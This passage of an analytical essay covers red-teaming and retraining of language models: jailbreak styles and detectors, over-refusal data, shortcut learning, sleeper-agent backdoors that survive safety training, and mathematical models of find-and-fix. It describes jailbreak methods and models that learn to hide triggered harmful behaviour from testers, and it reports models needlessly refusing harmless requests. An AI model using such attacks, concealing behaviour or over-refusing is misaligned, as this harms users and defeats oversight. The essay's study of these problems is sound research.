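That observation fits the more hopeful finite-stock hypothesis, that attackers have a limited set of skills and mostly recombine them in each new jailbreak. If so, training a model on all the skills could prepare it for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) develops this hypothesis. The researchers divided published attacks by date and used language models to extract the skills in the earlier ones, which are reusable techniques such as framing a request as fiction. They condensed these skills into a smaller dictionary and tested whether combinations of a few entries could account for the later attacks. They report that the earlier skills explained the later attacks well, and that the fit improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Training on varied combinations of skills also made models more resistant to attacks they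 had not seen.

A good fit is easier to achieve when the skills are broad. "Fictional frame" covers thousands of different prompts, and a model may resist some of them and fail on others. A dictionary that explains an attack afterward might not have helped anyone predict it. Even a small set of skills can produce many attacks. Thirty skills give 4,060 combinations of three, and each combination can be worded in different ways. The ring trick in Go is a single skill, yet new versions of it kept working for nine rounds.

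Attacks that people share online seem to change slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and harmless messages from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest, allowing it to flag one harmless message in 1,000. It caught 95.8% of the later jailbreaks. When they retrained it every week using its own predictions as labels, it caught 99.7%, the same share as with labels supplied by people.

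These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on a public website. The researchers sampled these templates repeatedly, according to user votes, and combined them with different harmful requests, so many "later" jailbreaks were old templates with new requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

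The detector did far worse on two families of machine-written attacks that were absent from its data, catching 10% of one and 14% of the other among attacks that got a harmful answer. A second system classified messages by their effect instead of their wording. It replaced the harmful request in a suspicious message with ten other harmful requests and checked whether a chat model answered them. This system caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. The machine-written attacks still shared something with ordinary jailbreaks that the first detector had not learned.

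*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its commercial filter when new threats appear after release. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples based on them, and the system retrains the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process. Over two months from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

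The rise to fifteen threats in two months may partly reflect faster processing rather than an endless supply of new ideas from attackers, since Sangfor's staff could previously handle only three or four a month. Some of the threats were new harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new styles of attack. The new styles included rewriting requests in classical Chinese, hiding them in mathematical symbols, and role-play. Role-play was already common in the earliest jailbreaks of chat models, so its appearance on a list of new threats in 2026 supports the finite-stock hypothesis. It also shows that a familiar style of attack can still get past a current filter. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and a threat counted as closed when the retrained filter passed the company's own tests, a weaker standard than surviving a new round of attacks.

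*DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously against a program whose attacks also evolve. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe messages across nine benchmarks, more than the other filters tested. This is encouraging, but the benchmarks are fixed collections that don't adapt to the filter.

### Predicting the next attack

One explanation for these results is that models learn surface patterns, such as particular phrases, from the attacks they train on. If so, rewording an old attack should make it work again, and attacks in an unfamiliar style should work as well as they did before the fix. The text-matching rules behaved much like this by design, and so did the detector that missed most of the machine-written attacks.

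Alternatively, a model may learn the concept but apply it only in situations that resemble its training data. Most reworded attacks should then fail, and attackers should have to search longer for ones that still work. KataGo fits this description better. After nine rounds it could handle every ring it had practised on, and a new attacker had little success when KataGo searched deeply, but unfamiliar rings still caused losses. The retrained filter's success against altered jailbreaks also suggests that it learned more than exact wording. If this explanation is right, practice on one concept should do little against an attack that exploits another, such as the attack in which KataGo gives stones away.

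The finite-stock hypothesis is about attackers, so it can be true whichever of these a model has learned. It predicts that the next style of attack will consist mostly of known skills, and that training on many combinations of those skills will protect a model before the style appears. It also predicts that displacement should then slow as the untried combinations run out. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the other two. Attackers do reuse old skills, but the adaptive attackers in the Go and chat experiments succeeded with little else.

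A developer could test the finite-stock hypothesis directly with Peng and colleagues' six styles. They could train one filter on examples of five styles and another on many combinations of the skills in those five, then let people attack both filters using the sixth style. If both filters learn only surface patterns, neither should offer much protection. If the hypothesis is right and the sixth style mostly reuses skills from the other five, people should take noticeably longer to get past the filter trained on combinations than the other one.

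## Failures that retraining creates

The attackers that beat the retrained Go programs could usually beat earlier versions too, so most of those failures were old. But retraining can also create new failures, which the saved-version test reveals. It can do this by making a model too cautious, overwriting something it had learned, leaving it reliant on another misleading cue, or teaching it to hide a behaviour during tests.

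### Refusing harmless requests

Retraining a chat model to refuse harmful requests it previously answered can also make it refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Unless the training data also include harmless requests that look similar, the training doesn't penalise the model for refusing them. For example, after training on many requests about killing people, the model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

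Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 downloadable models. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded to look dangerous:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
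| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, there was almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers (r = −0.03). This suggests that safer models do not always over-refuse more. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both.

Particular words seem to trigger many of the needless refusals. Llama-3-8B would not help a user create a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech", and it refused to respond to someone who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. Hateful messages often mention religious and ethnic groups, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a warning sign. However, Al Hasan and Biswas compared different models, so their figures don't show what a single retraining changed. Most of the models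 were also small and no longer current.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares models before and after safety training. It reports that one method, R2D, made models refuse many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. Another method, SafeChain, reduced needless refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests.

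Results for current models are mixed. Anthropic reports that, in tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious computer security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. However, it reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

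Needless refusals can be very rare. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Even small increases can matter, because harmless requests are common. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and retraining cuts the success rate of harmful messages from 10% to 1%. That removes nine failures per million messages. If the same retraining makes the model refuse another 0.1% of harmless messages, it adds about 1,000 failures per million. The model then fails more often overall, although one dangerous answer may do more damage than 1,000 needless refusals.

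A developer therefore has to measure both errors. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology requests with different levels of risk. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but it barely distinguished risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and distinguished the two kinds of request better.

### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so adjusting them to fix one answer can change others. Including old examples in the training mix limits this forgetting, because training then also corrects old answers that start to go wrong. Forgetting may be why one of the hate-speech classifiers did worse than its predecessor on later test messages, though chance could also explain that result.

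Forgetting is not inevitable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models safety training, then trained them to be more helpful, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 50 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 90 after safety training alone, and 80 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the later training erased the gain, and 1 means it had no effect. The gains largely persisted in every model tested. Because these are overall scores, a model could keep its average while doing worse on some questions and better on others.

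Developers who retrain models on discovered failures also worry that safety training will damage ordinary skills. Redwood's filter is encouraging because readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

### Reliance on a second shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made a set of car images with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The task was to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object beside them, such as a stop sign. Country cars appeared with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

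The researchers then tried to stop the classifier from relying on the background, either by giving some training images more weight or by using a more balanced selection of them. Their results imply these accuracies:

| Test images | Standard training | Background corrected by reweighting | Background corrected by balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Unusual background only | 83.2% | 91.8% | 93.9% |
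| Unusual object only | 86.5% | 69.1% | 56.2% |
| Both unusual | 29.3% | 39.5% | 56.8% |

Both corrections worked on images with an unusual background. But on images with only an unusual object, reweighting lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 69.1%, so it created failures on at least 17% of them. Similarly, when the researchers corrected for the object alone, the classifier did worse on unusual backgrounds.

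Another method they tested, Just Train Twice, resembles a round of attack and retraining. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. When the first model had seen the training images once, the second relied less on the background than a standard classifier but did worse on unusual objects. After two passes, the second model did better on unusual objects but worse on unusual backgrounds. The second model's new failures therefore depended on which mistakes the first had made.

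Li and colleagues describe this as a classifier relying more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the same failures can appear even if it doesn't. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds to a score if it points to the right answer and subtracts from it otherwise, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car's shape counts for 2, the background for 1.5 and the object for 2.5:

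- With a usual background and an unusual object, the score is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the classifier is right.
- Once retraining removes the background from the decision, the score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it is wrong.
- With both cues unusual, the score rises from −2 to −0.5, which is still wrong but closer to right.

The classifier relies on the object as much as before. It fails because the background used to cancel out the misleading object and no longer does. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The car results are consistent with this, since accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose after either correction.

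Removing the object first would have avoided the problem in this example, because the shape outweighs the background. Chat model developers can't easily do the same, since there are many more cues and nobody has a complete list. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that evaluations usually check only shortcuts researchers already know about.

Li and colleagues did correct both shortcuts at once, by training separate final layers on images altered in different ways and combining their predictions. Accuracy on the usual mix of images was 96.7%, compared with 97.6% for standard training, and fell by only about six percentage points when both cues were unusual. The method requires knowing the shortcuts in advance, but it shows that fixing one failure need not create another or greatly reduce ordinary accuracy.

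Wrong labels can also create failures. In one of Alavi's simulations, the training data were perfect except for one example in 1,000, whose true cue had changed while its label had not. The classifier fitted this example after 873 training steps, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero. Limiting the size of the classifier's weights made it less fragile. Real data are rarely so clean, so a single wrong label should usually do less harm, but a developer who retrains on unchecked breaks risks adding many.

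### Learning to hide a behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave harmfully only when the input contained a particular trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive standard safety training, and training on attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

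Retraining could hide a failure if testers don't know the exact trigger but find similar inputs that also set off the behaviour. Retraining on those inputs teaches the model to behave well on inputs close to the trigger, while the real trigger still works. The failure isn't new, because the trigger also worked on the earlier version, but testers are now less likely to find it, so the model looks safer than it is.

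*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if safety training can't remove a behaviour that researchers planted and know about, it is unlikely to remove one that arises unnoticed. That doesn't necessarily follow, because Hubinger and colleagues tied the behaviour to a trigger, while an accidental one might appear on many kinds of input, where attackers could find it and training could act on it. The experiment shows that concealment is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary retraining causes it.

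### New releases that are easier to attack

A new release usually differs from the last in size, design and training data, as well as in the failures its developer has fixed. Two studies in 2026 ran automated attacks on successive releases, and each found a newer model easier to break than the one before it.

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, using an attack program that Mitra, who works at Rota Labs, had developed in earlier work. The program keeps the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and harmful subject, then varies these attacks to find better ones. It succeeded 59.4% of the time against the first generation, 45.5% against the second, 68.7% against the third and 33.9% against the fourth.

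The same rise and fall appeared when Mitra gave every generation the same 400 harmful requests without any adaptation. This is good evidence of created failures, because Gemma 3 failed more often than Gemma 2 on identical requests and so must have failed on some that Gemma 2 handled. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the attack success rate rose from 29% to 99% for misinformation requests, but only from 22% to 29% for harassment requests.

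The exact rates are much less certain. Mitra ran the program only three times per model and had a small language model judge the answers. On 52 answers, a larger model's judgments of harm matched the small model's only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.15). The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters. Mitra suggests that adding image processing may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but acknowledges that other causes are possible, such as changes in the data or training methods. Gemma 4 also processes images and was the hardest to attack.

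*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The lab makes HackAgent, the attack software used in the study, so it has an interest in showing that the software works. Franco ran two kinds of attack against all three models. A persuasion attack rewrites the request once, for example by giving it a professional purpose, while a tree search tries many versions and builds on the most promising. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five language models classified the answer as harmful.

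| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, success when answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success when answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

On the combined measure, Fable 5.1 lost more than Fable 5 had gained. But much of Fable 5's resistance to tree search came from answering fewer attempts, and the three models differ much less when only answered attempts are counted. The difference in persuasion remains. Fable 5 was the most robust no matter how many judges had to agree, while Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges were enough.

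A newer language model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which seriously weakens the comparison between the two models. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved persuasion and tree search about equally, and would not explain why Fable 5.1 became more resistant on child safety. The first point is doubtful because a persuasion attack depends on a single piece of writing, whereas tree search can make up for weak writing with more tries, so a better writer might help persuasion more. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

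Anthropic's own tests support the direction of the change, though not its size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Making the model less cautious may have brought back some failures that earlier training had fixed, but neither the system card nor Franco's study establishes the cause.

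### Regression tests

Software developers catch failures that a change creates with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that old features still work. For a chat model, the tests should include old breaks, ordinary requests that earlier versions handled well, and harmless near-copies of the breaks. XSTest, another benchmark that Al Hasan and Biswas used, pairs safe and unsafe prompts with a similar structure. If a new version refuses both prompts in a pair, it has probably learned to react to the wording, and if it answers both, the fix has failed.

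The developer must keep these prompts, like any test data, out of training. Attacks saved from other versions are also useful. Mitra replayed each generation's attacks on the others, and they worked 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. The developer should also break down the results by subject, as Franco recommends, because an average can hide a large change. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, tree search became about half as successful on child safety requests, while persuasion's success rate on crime and fraud requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

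Detecting rare failures requires large test sets. If needless refusals rise from 0.05% to 0.23%, a set of 1,000 harmless requests would produce about two refusals instead of zero or one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests, the developer would expect 23 instead of five. Even a very large set covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to include, so people still have to attack each new version.

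## A mathematical model of finding and fixing rare failures

People who attack each new version of a model tend to find its common failures quickly and may never reach the rare ones. A simple probability model shows how fast the discovery rate should fall as a developer fixes the failures these people find.

Suppose a model has N separate failure regions, and each attempt lands in region i with probability p_i. The first time an attempt lands in a region, the developer fixes the whole region at once. The fix changes nothing else, and the attackers keep searching in the same way. None of these assumptions is quite true, but they make the calculation easy.

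Region i survives one attempt with probability 1 − p_i, so it survives t independent attempts with probability (1 − p_i)^t. If it is still there, the next attempt lands in it with probability p_i. Adding up the regions gives:

expected discovery rate after t attempts = sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^t

### An upper limit on the discovery rate

After many attempts, regions of intermediate probability contribute most to the expected rate, because common regions have almost certainly gone and very rare ones, though they have probably survived, add little to it. The term p(1 − p)^t is largest when p = 1/(t + 1), and it is always less than 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. After 1,000 attempts, no region can add more than 0.037 percentage points to the expected rate. With N regions, the expected rate is therefore always below N/(et).

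Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this limit for faults in ordinary software that has run for a time t. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed that it also holds when t counts separate tests. Calculating the limit requires only the number of faults, not how often each one causes a failure. With 1,000 regions, about 368,000 attempts guarantee an expected failure rate below 0.1%.

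Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records from a telephone switch, assuming that the switch had 1.5 times as many faults as people had found. The average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. It dropped after extensive use, apparently when operators installed switches at new sites and used them in new ways. The comparison is a fairly weak test because the assumed number of faults came partly from the same records.

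For a language model, the main difficulty is that nobody knows N, the number of faults. Software engineers can estimate it roughly from a program's length, but a language model has no comparable measure. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a system had infinitely many infinitely small faults, fixing them would never change the failure rate.

### Two models that both start at 20%

The discovery rate depends heavily on how the failures are divided among regions. Suppose attackers succeed in 20% of first attempts on each of two models. One model has 1,000 equal regions, each accounting for 0.02% of attempts. The other has a long tail of regions, with p_i = 0.1216/i². Its most common region accounts for 12.2% of attempts, the next for 3.0%, and the hundredth for about one attempt in 82,000.

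For the long tail, an integral gives a close approximation to the sum. With c = 0.1216, the rate is ½√(πc/t), or about 0.31/√t.

| Attempts so far | Discovery rate, 1,000 equal regions | Discovery rate, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 0.98% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 0.31% |
| 50,000 | 0.0009% | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 0.031% |

In the model with equal regions, the developer has fixed about 20 regions after 100 attempts, and the rate has hardly moved. The supply of failures is still finite, and after 50,000 attempts the chance that any region remains is only about 4%.

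With the long tail, fixing about six regions in the first 100 attempts removes nearly 85% of the failures. Another 100 attempts only bring the rate down to 2.2%, although a developer might expect them to remove almost all the remaining failures. After about 23,000 attempts, the model whose early results looked hopeless has the lower discovery rate of the two. The early trend is therefore a poor guide to how many failures remain, and a developer needs other information, such as how many regions the attackers have hit only once.

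Koopman (2018) made a similar comparison for self-driving cars in slides for a NASA workshop. Two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and engineers test each car for a billion miles. One car has 100 possible surprises, each appearing once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals each of them about ten times, so the engineers can probably fix them all. The other car has 100,000 possible surprises, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only 1% of these, and fixing them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The second car's surprises are also finite in number, but its discovery rate would look flat for longer than anyone could practically test.

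If all failure regions were equally common, rounds of equal size should each cut the failure rate by the same percentage. In the rounds of offensive messages collected by Dinan and colleagues, the attackers' success rate fell by 58% and then by 41%, which fits a mix of common and rare regions better. Two drops are weak evidence, though, because attackers who get better with practice would also make the model's later improvements look smaller.

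### The price of a tenfold improvement

More generally, suppose that p_i = c/i^α, where α is greater than 1. A larger α means that the probabilities fall more steeply from one region to the next. The way the rate falls follows from a short argument:

1. After t attempts, attackers have probably found the regions with p_i well above 1/t and missed those well below it.
2. The boundary is near region k, where c/k^α = 1/t. So k grows in proportion to t^(1/α).
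3. The regions beyond k have a total probability of roughly c × k^(1−α)/(α − 1).
4. Substituting for k, the discovery rate falls in proportion to t^(−(1 − 1/α)).

| α | The rate falls in proportion to | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | t^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1.5 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | t^(−2/3) | about 32 times as many |

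At α = 2, a developer who has made 10,000 attempts and wants a tenth as many discoveries has to make a million. If the budget grows by the same amount each year, the yearly improvements get smaller.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same law for how a learning program's errors fall as it sees more data. The program memorises each example and makes errors only on examples it hasn't seen, just as attackers in the find-and-fix model succeed only in regions nobody has hit before. The mathematics also describes the search for new species. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects general results about sampling from a population with infinitely many species.

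Real failures need not follow a power law. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, cites research in which the logarithms of software fault rates followed a bell curve. Such faults are finite in number, but some cause failures far more often than others, so their behavior would fall between that of the two examples. No comparable measurement exists for the studies of attack and retraining, so nobody knows which α, if any, suits a chat model.

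*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a long tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing the failures that occur. A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, goes further and argues that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. In this section's model, every fix still helps, so whether the process fails depends on how low the failure rate has to be and how many attempts the developer can make.

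### Incomplete fixes and fixes that spread

Sometimes a developer needs several examples before a fix works. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault must cause d failures before engineers correct it, the limit rises from N/(et) to Nd/(et). In the model with equal regions, if each fix works half the time, the rate after 10,000 attempts is about 7.4% instead of 2.7%.

Fixes that cover only part of a region do more damage in the long run. Suppose each fix removes half of what remains of a region. The remainder is harder to hit, so attackers take longer to find it, and the next fix again leaves half. The rate is about 9.2% after 10,000 attempts and 2.6% after 50,000. Complete fixes would have brought it to 0.0009% by then. With partial fixes, the rate eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, because no region ever disappears and even a model with a modest number of regions acquires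 a long tail.

Attackers return to partly fixed weaknesses in ordinary software. Stone (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, examined 18 security holes that attackers had exploited in the first half of that year before a fix was available. At least nine were variants of holes that vendors had already patched. For the whole year, Google (2023) counted 41 such holes, of which 17 were variants of previously reported ones. These shares are much higher than the 7% of security fixes that Li and Paxson found incomplete, but they are shares of the holes attackers chose to exploit, and an incomplete fix gives attackers a convenient place to start.

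Retraining can also remove failures outside the region that attackers hit. If each fix in the model with equal regions also removes one other region at random, the rate after 10,000 attempts is 0.37% instead of 2.7%. With a long tail, the benefit depends on whether the fixes reach rare regions. Generating imitations of each jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did, may provide some of this benefit by covering variants nobody has tried yet.

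### Fixes that create failures

Suppose each fix on the long-tailed model creates one new region, which attackers hit once in 1,000 attempts. Early fixes still lower the discovery rate because they remove much larger regions than they create. Later fixes remove smaller and smaller regions, while the regions they create stay the same size. The discovery rate reaches a minimum of about 2.7% after roughly 500 attempts and then rises. After 10,000 attempts it is about 6.4%, compared with 0.31% if fixes created no new regions.

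Bishop and Bloomfield are more optimistic about faulty fixes, arguing that a fault introduced by a correction is soon subject to nearly the same limit as the fault it replaced. In one of their datasets, such a fault caused a failure far earlier than predicted but had little effect on reliability afterwards. Their argument works if bad fixes are occasional, because each chain of replacement faults then ends. The chains in the example above never end because every fix creates another failure.

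The model leaves out forgetting, which causes the ε² limit that Shirali and colleagues found for repeated rounds.

### Attackers who change their search or repeat themselves

If attackers change their methods, the probabilities p_i change too. Bishop gives an example of a program with one shared section and two branches, all of the same length. Testers send 99% of their tests down one branch and 1% down the other, but users later use both branches equally. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 17 times as high for users as for testers, almost entirely because of the neglected branch. If the testers had divided their tests evenly, the average limit would have stayed the same however users divided their use.

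This calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code. For a chat model, nobody knows how many failures each attack style might reveal, so a red team cannot calculate the best way to divide its attempts among styles. Still, another 1,000 attempts at role-play probably lower the rate less than 1,000 attempts in a style that nobody has tried.

When attackers take up a new style, the discovery rate can jump and then fall again. Bishop and Bloomfield predict this "saw-tooth" pattern for software with several modes of use. The original limit still applies in the long run if attackers eventually cover every mode, but they may keep inventing new modes.

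Better tools can have the same effect. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox developers fixed 22 security bugs after searching the browser's code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 more vulnerabilities. Most of these had probably been almost impossible to find with the earlier methods. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite", partly because people designed the browser in modules that they can understand. That is plausible for Firefox, but a finite number can still be very large, and nobody designed a language model's parameters in this way. The evidence that few defects remain would be stronger if another new tool, as different from Mythos as Mythos was from Opus 4.6, found very little.

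Correlated attempts slow the search even if the methods don't change. If an attacker tries ten nearly identical versions of each idea, 10,000 attempts explore about as much as 1,000 independent ones. The expected rate on the model with equal regions would then be 16.4% instead of 2.7%.

Real developers also wait until the end of a round to retrain. In a first round of 100 attempts on the long-tailed model, attackers would record about 20 breaks but hit only about six regions, so counting breaks would exaggerate how much they had explored. The fooling rate would be 20% in that round and, after retraining, about 3% at the start of the next.

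### Can someone always find another failure?

In the find-and-fix model, failures can run out if there are finitely many regions. Some researchers argue that for language models this will never happen. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that a prompt can bring out an unwanted behaviour in any model that meets these conditions:

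- The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a weight w above zero, and a well-behaved part.
- The badly behaved part goes on behaving badly after any prompt.
- Text from the two parts is different enough to tell them apart. Each sentence from the bad part is, on average, evidence of at least a fixed strength, β, that the bad part wrote it.
- The model's parameters do not change during the attack, and the prompt can be as long as necessary.

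The attacker writes a prompt in the style of the badly behaved part, and each sentence raises the odds that the continuation will also come from that part. If w is about two in a billion and β is 5, values within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models, each sentence multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148. Four sentences bring the odds to roughly even, and a fifth makes the bad part about 150 times as likely as the good one.

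The length of prompt that the theorem guarantees to be enough, in sentences, is:

(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is the allowed gap between the model's behaviour and the bad part's. If retraining makes w 1,000 times smaller, the guaranteed length grows by ln(1,000)/5, or only about 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds the same amount. A developer could in principle limit prompts to a few sentences, but that would make most chat models useless.

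Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, then put sentences from the copy into the original model's prompt. The original stopped being agreeable after about three sentences. They also found that β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the version before safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

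The theorem's conditions are stricter than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, the result covers any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. But the proof requires a part of the model that behaves badly after every prompt, so a small chance of one bad answer is not enough. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit this description. Their attack also requires text in the style of the bad part. Such text is easy to write for a disagreeable personality, but someone who wants dangerous instructions may be unable to write several convincing sentences of them.

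Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a more general claim, which does not depend on how a language model works. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. It covers any "checker" that enforces a policy on prompts, such as a filter:

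1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. For any number n, programs of length n or less can output only finitely many of them. So for some forbidden prompts it is true that every program that outputs them is longer than n.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for one such prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one and output the prompt.
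4. If n is large enough, the search program is itself shorter than n, which is a contradiction.

So the checker can never verify some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. In June 2026, NIST announced the result as proof that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof alone. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of programs that could output a prompt, but a filter doesn't need this information to block the prompt. For example, a filter that rejects every message is finite and lets no attack through. Ruling out useful filters would require showing that no finite set of rules can separate forbidden requests from ordinary ones. Vassilev gives good reasons to expect this, such as the ambiguity of language and the ease of hiding a request in fiction, but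 they are not part of the proof.

A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev argues that in practice nobody could ever check them all.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed many such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and similarly concluded that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but that others are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

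Even if some failure always exists, neither argument gives the probability that an attempt will find it. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding exploits, and that new rules make attacks harder because old prompts may stop working. NIST says that the goal should be to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

In the long-tailed model, there is always another failure to find. After the developer has made 10,000 attempts and fixed the failures found, an attacker needs about 320 attempts on average to find the next one. After a million, an attacker needs about 3,200. The developer therefore has to search 100 times as much to make each new failure take ten times as many attempts to find. That may still be worthwhile, since the developer searches once and every new attacker needs the extra attempts, unless attackers share what they find.

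## Estimating the failures nobody has found

The two models in the find-and-fix example both failed on 20% of attempts at first, but their failures were spread out very differently. A developer can tell such models apart by counting repeated failures before retraining. Suppose attackers collect 200 breaks on each model. On the model with 1,000 equally common failure regions, they would hit about 164 regions exactly once. On the long-tailed model, they would hit only about 10 exactly once, because most breaks would land in a few common regions. When many regions have been hit only once, the same attackers still have a lot left to find.

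### Types seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it from codebreaking work in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how much a survey of species has missed. The developer sorts the breaks into types and counts the types with a single example:

chance that the next break is of a new type ≈ number of types seen once / number of breaks

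If attackers have found 200 breaks and 30 types appeared only once, the chance that the next break is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%. If we set aside one of the 200 breaks at random, there is a 30 in 200 chance that none of the other 199 is of the same type. We compare the next break with the 200 the developer already has instead of with 199, so its chance of being a new type is almost the same.

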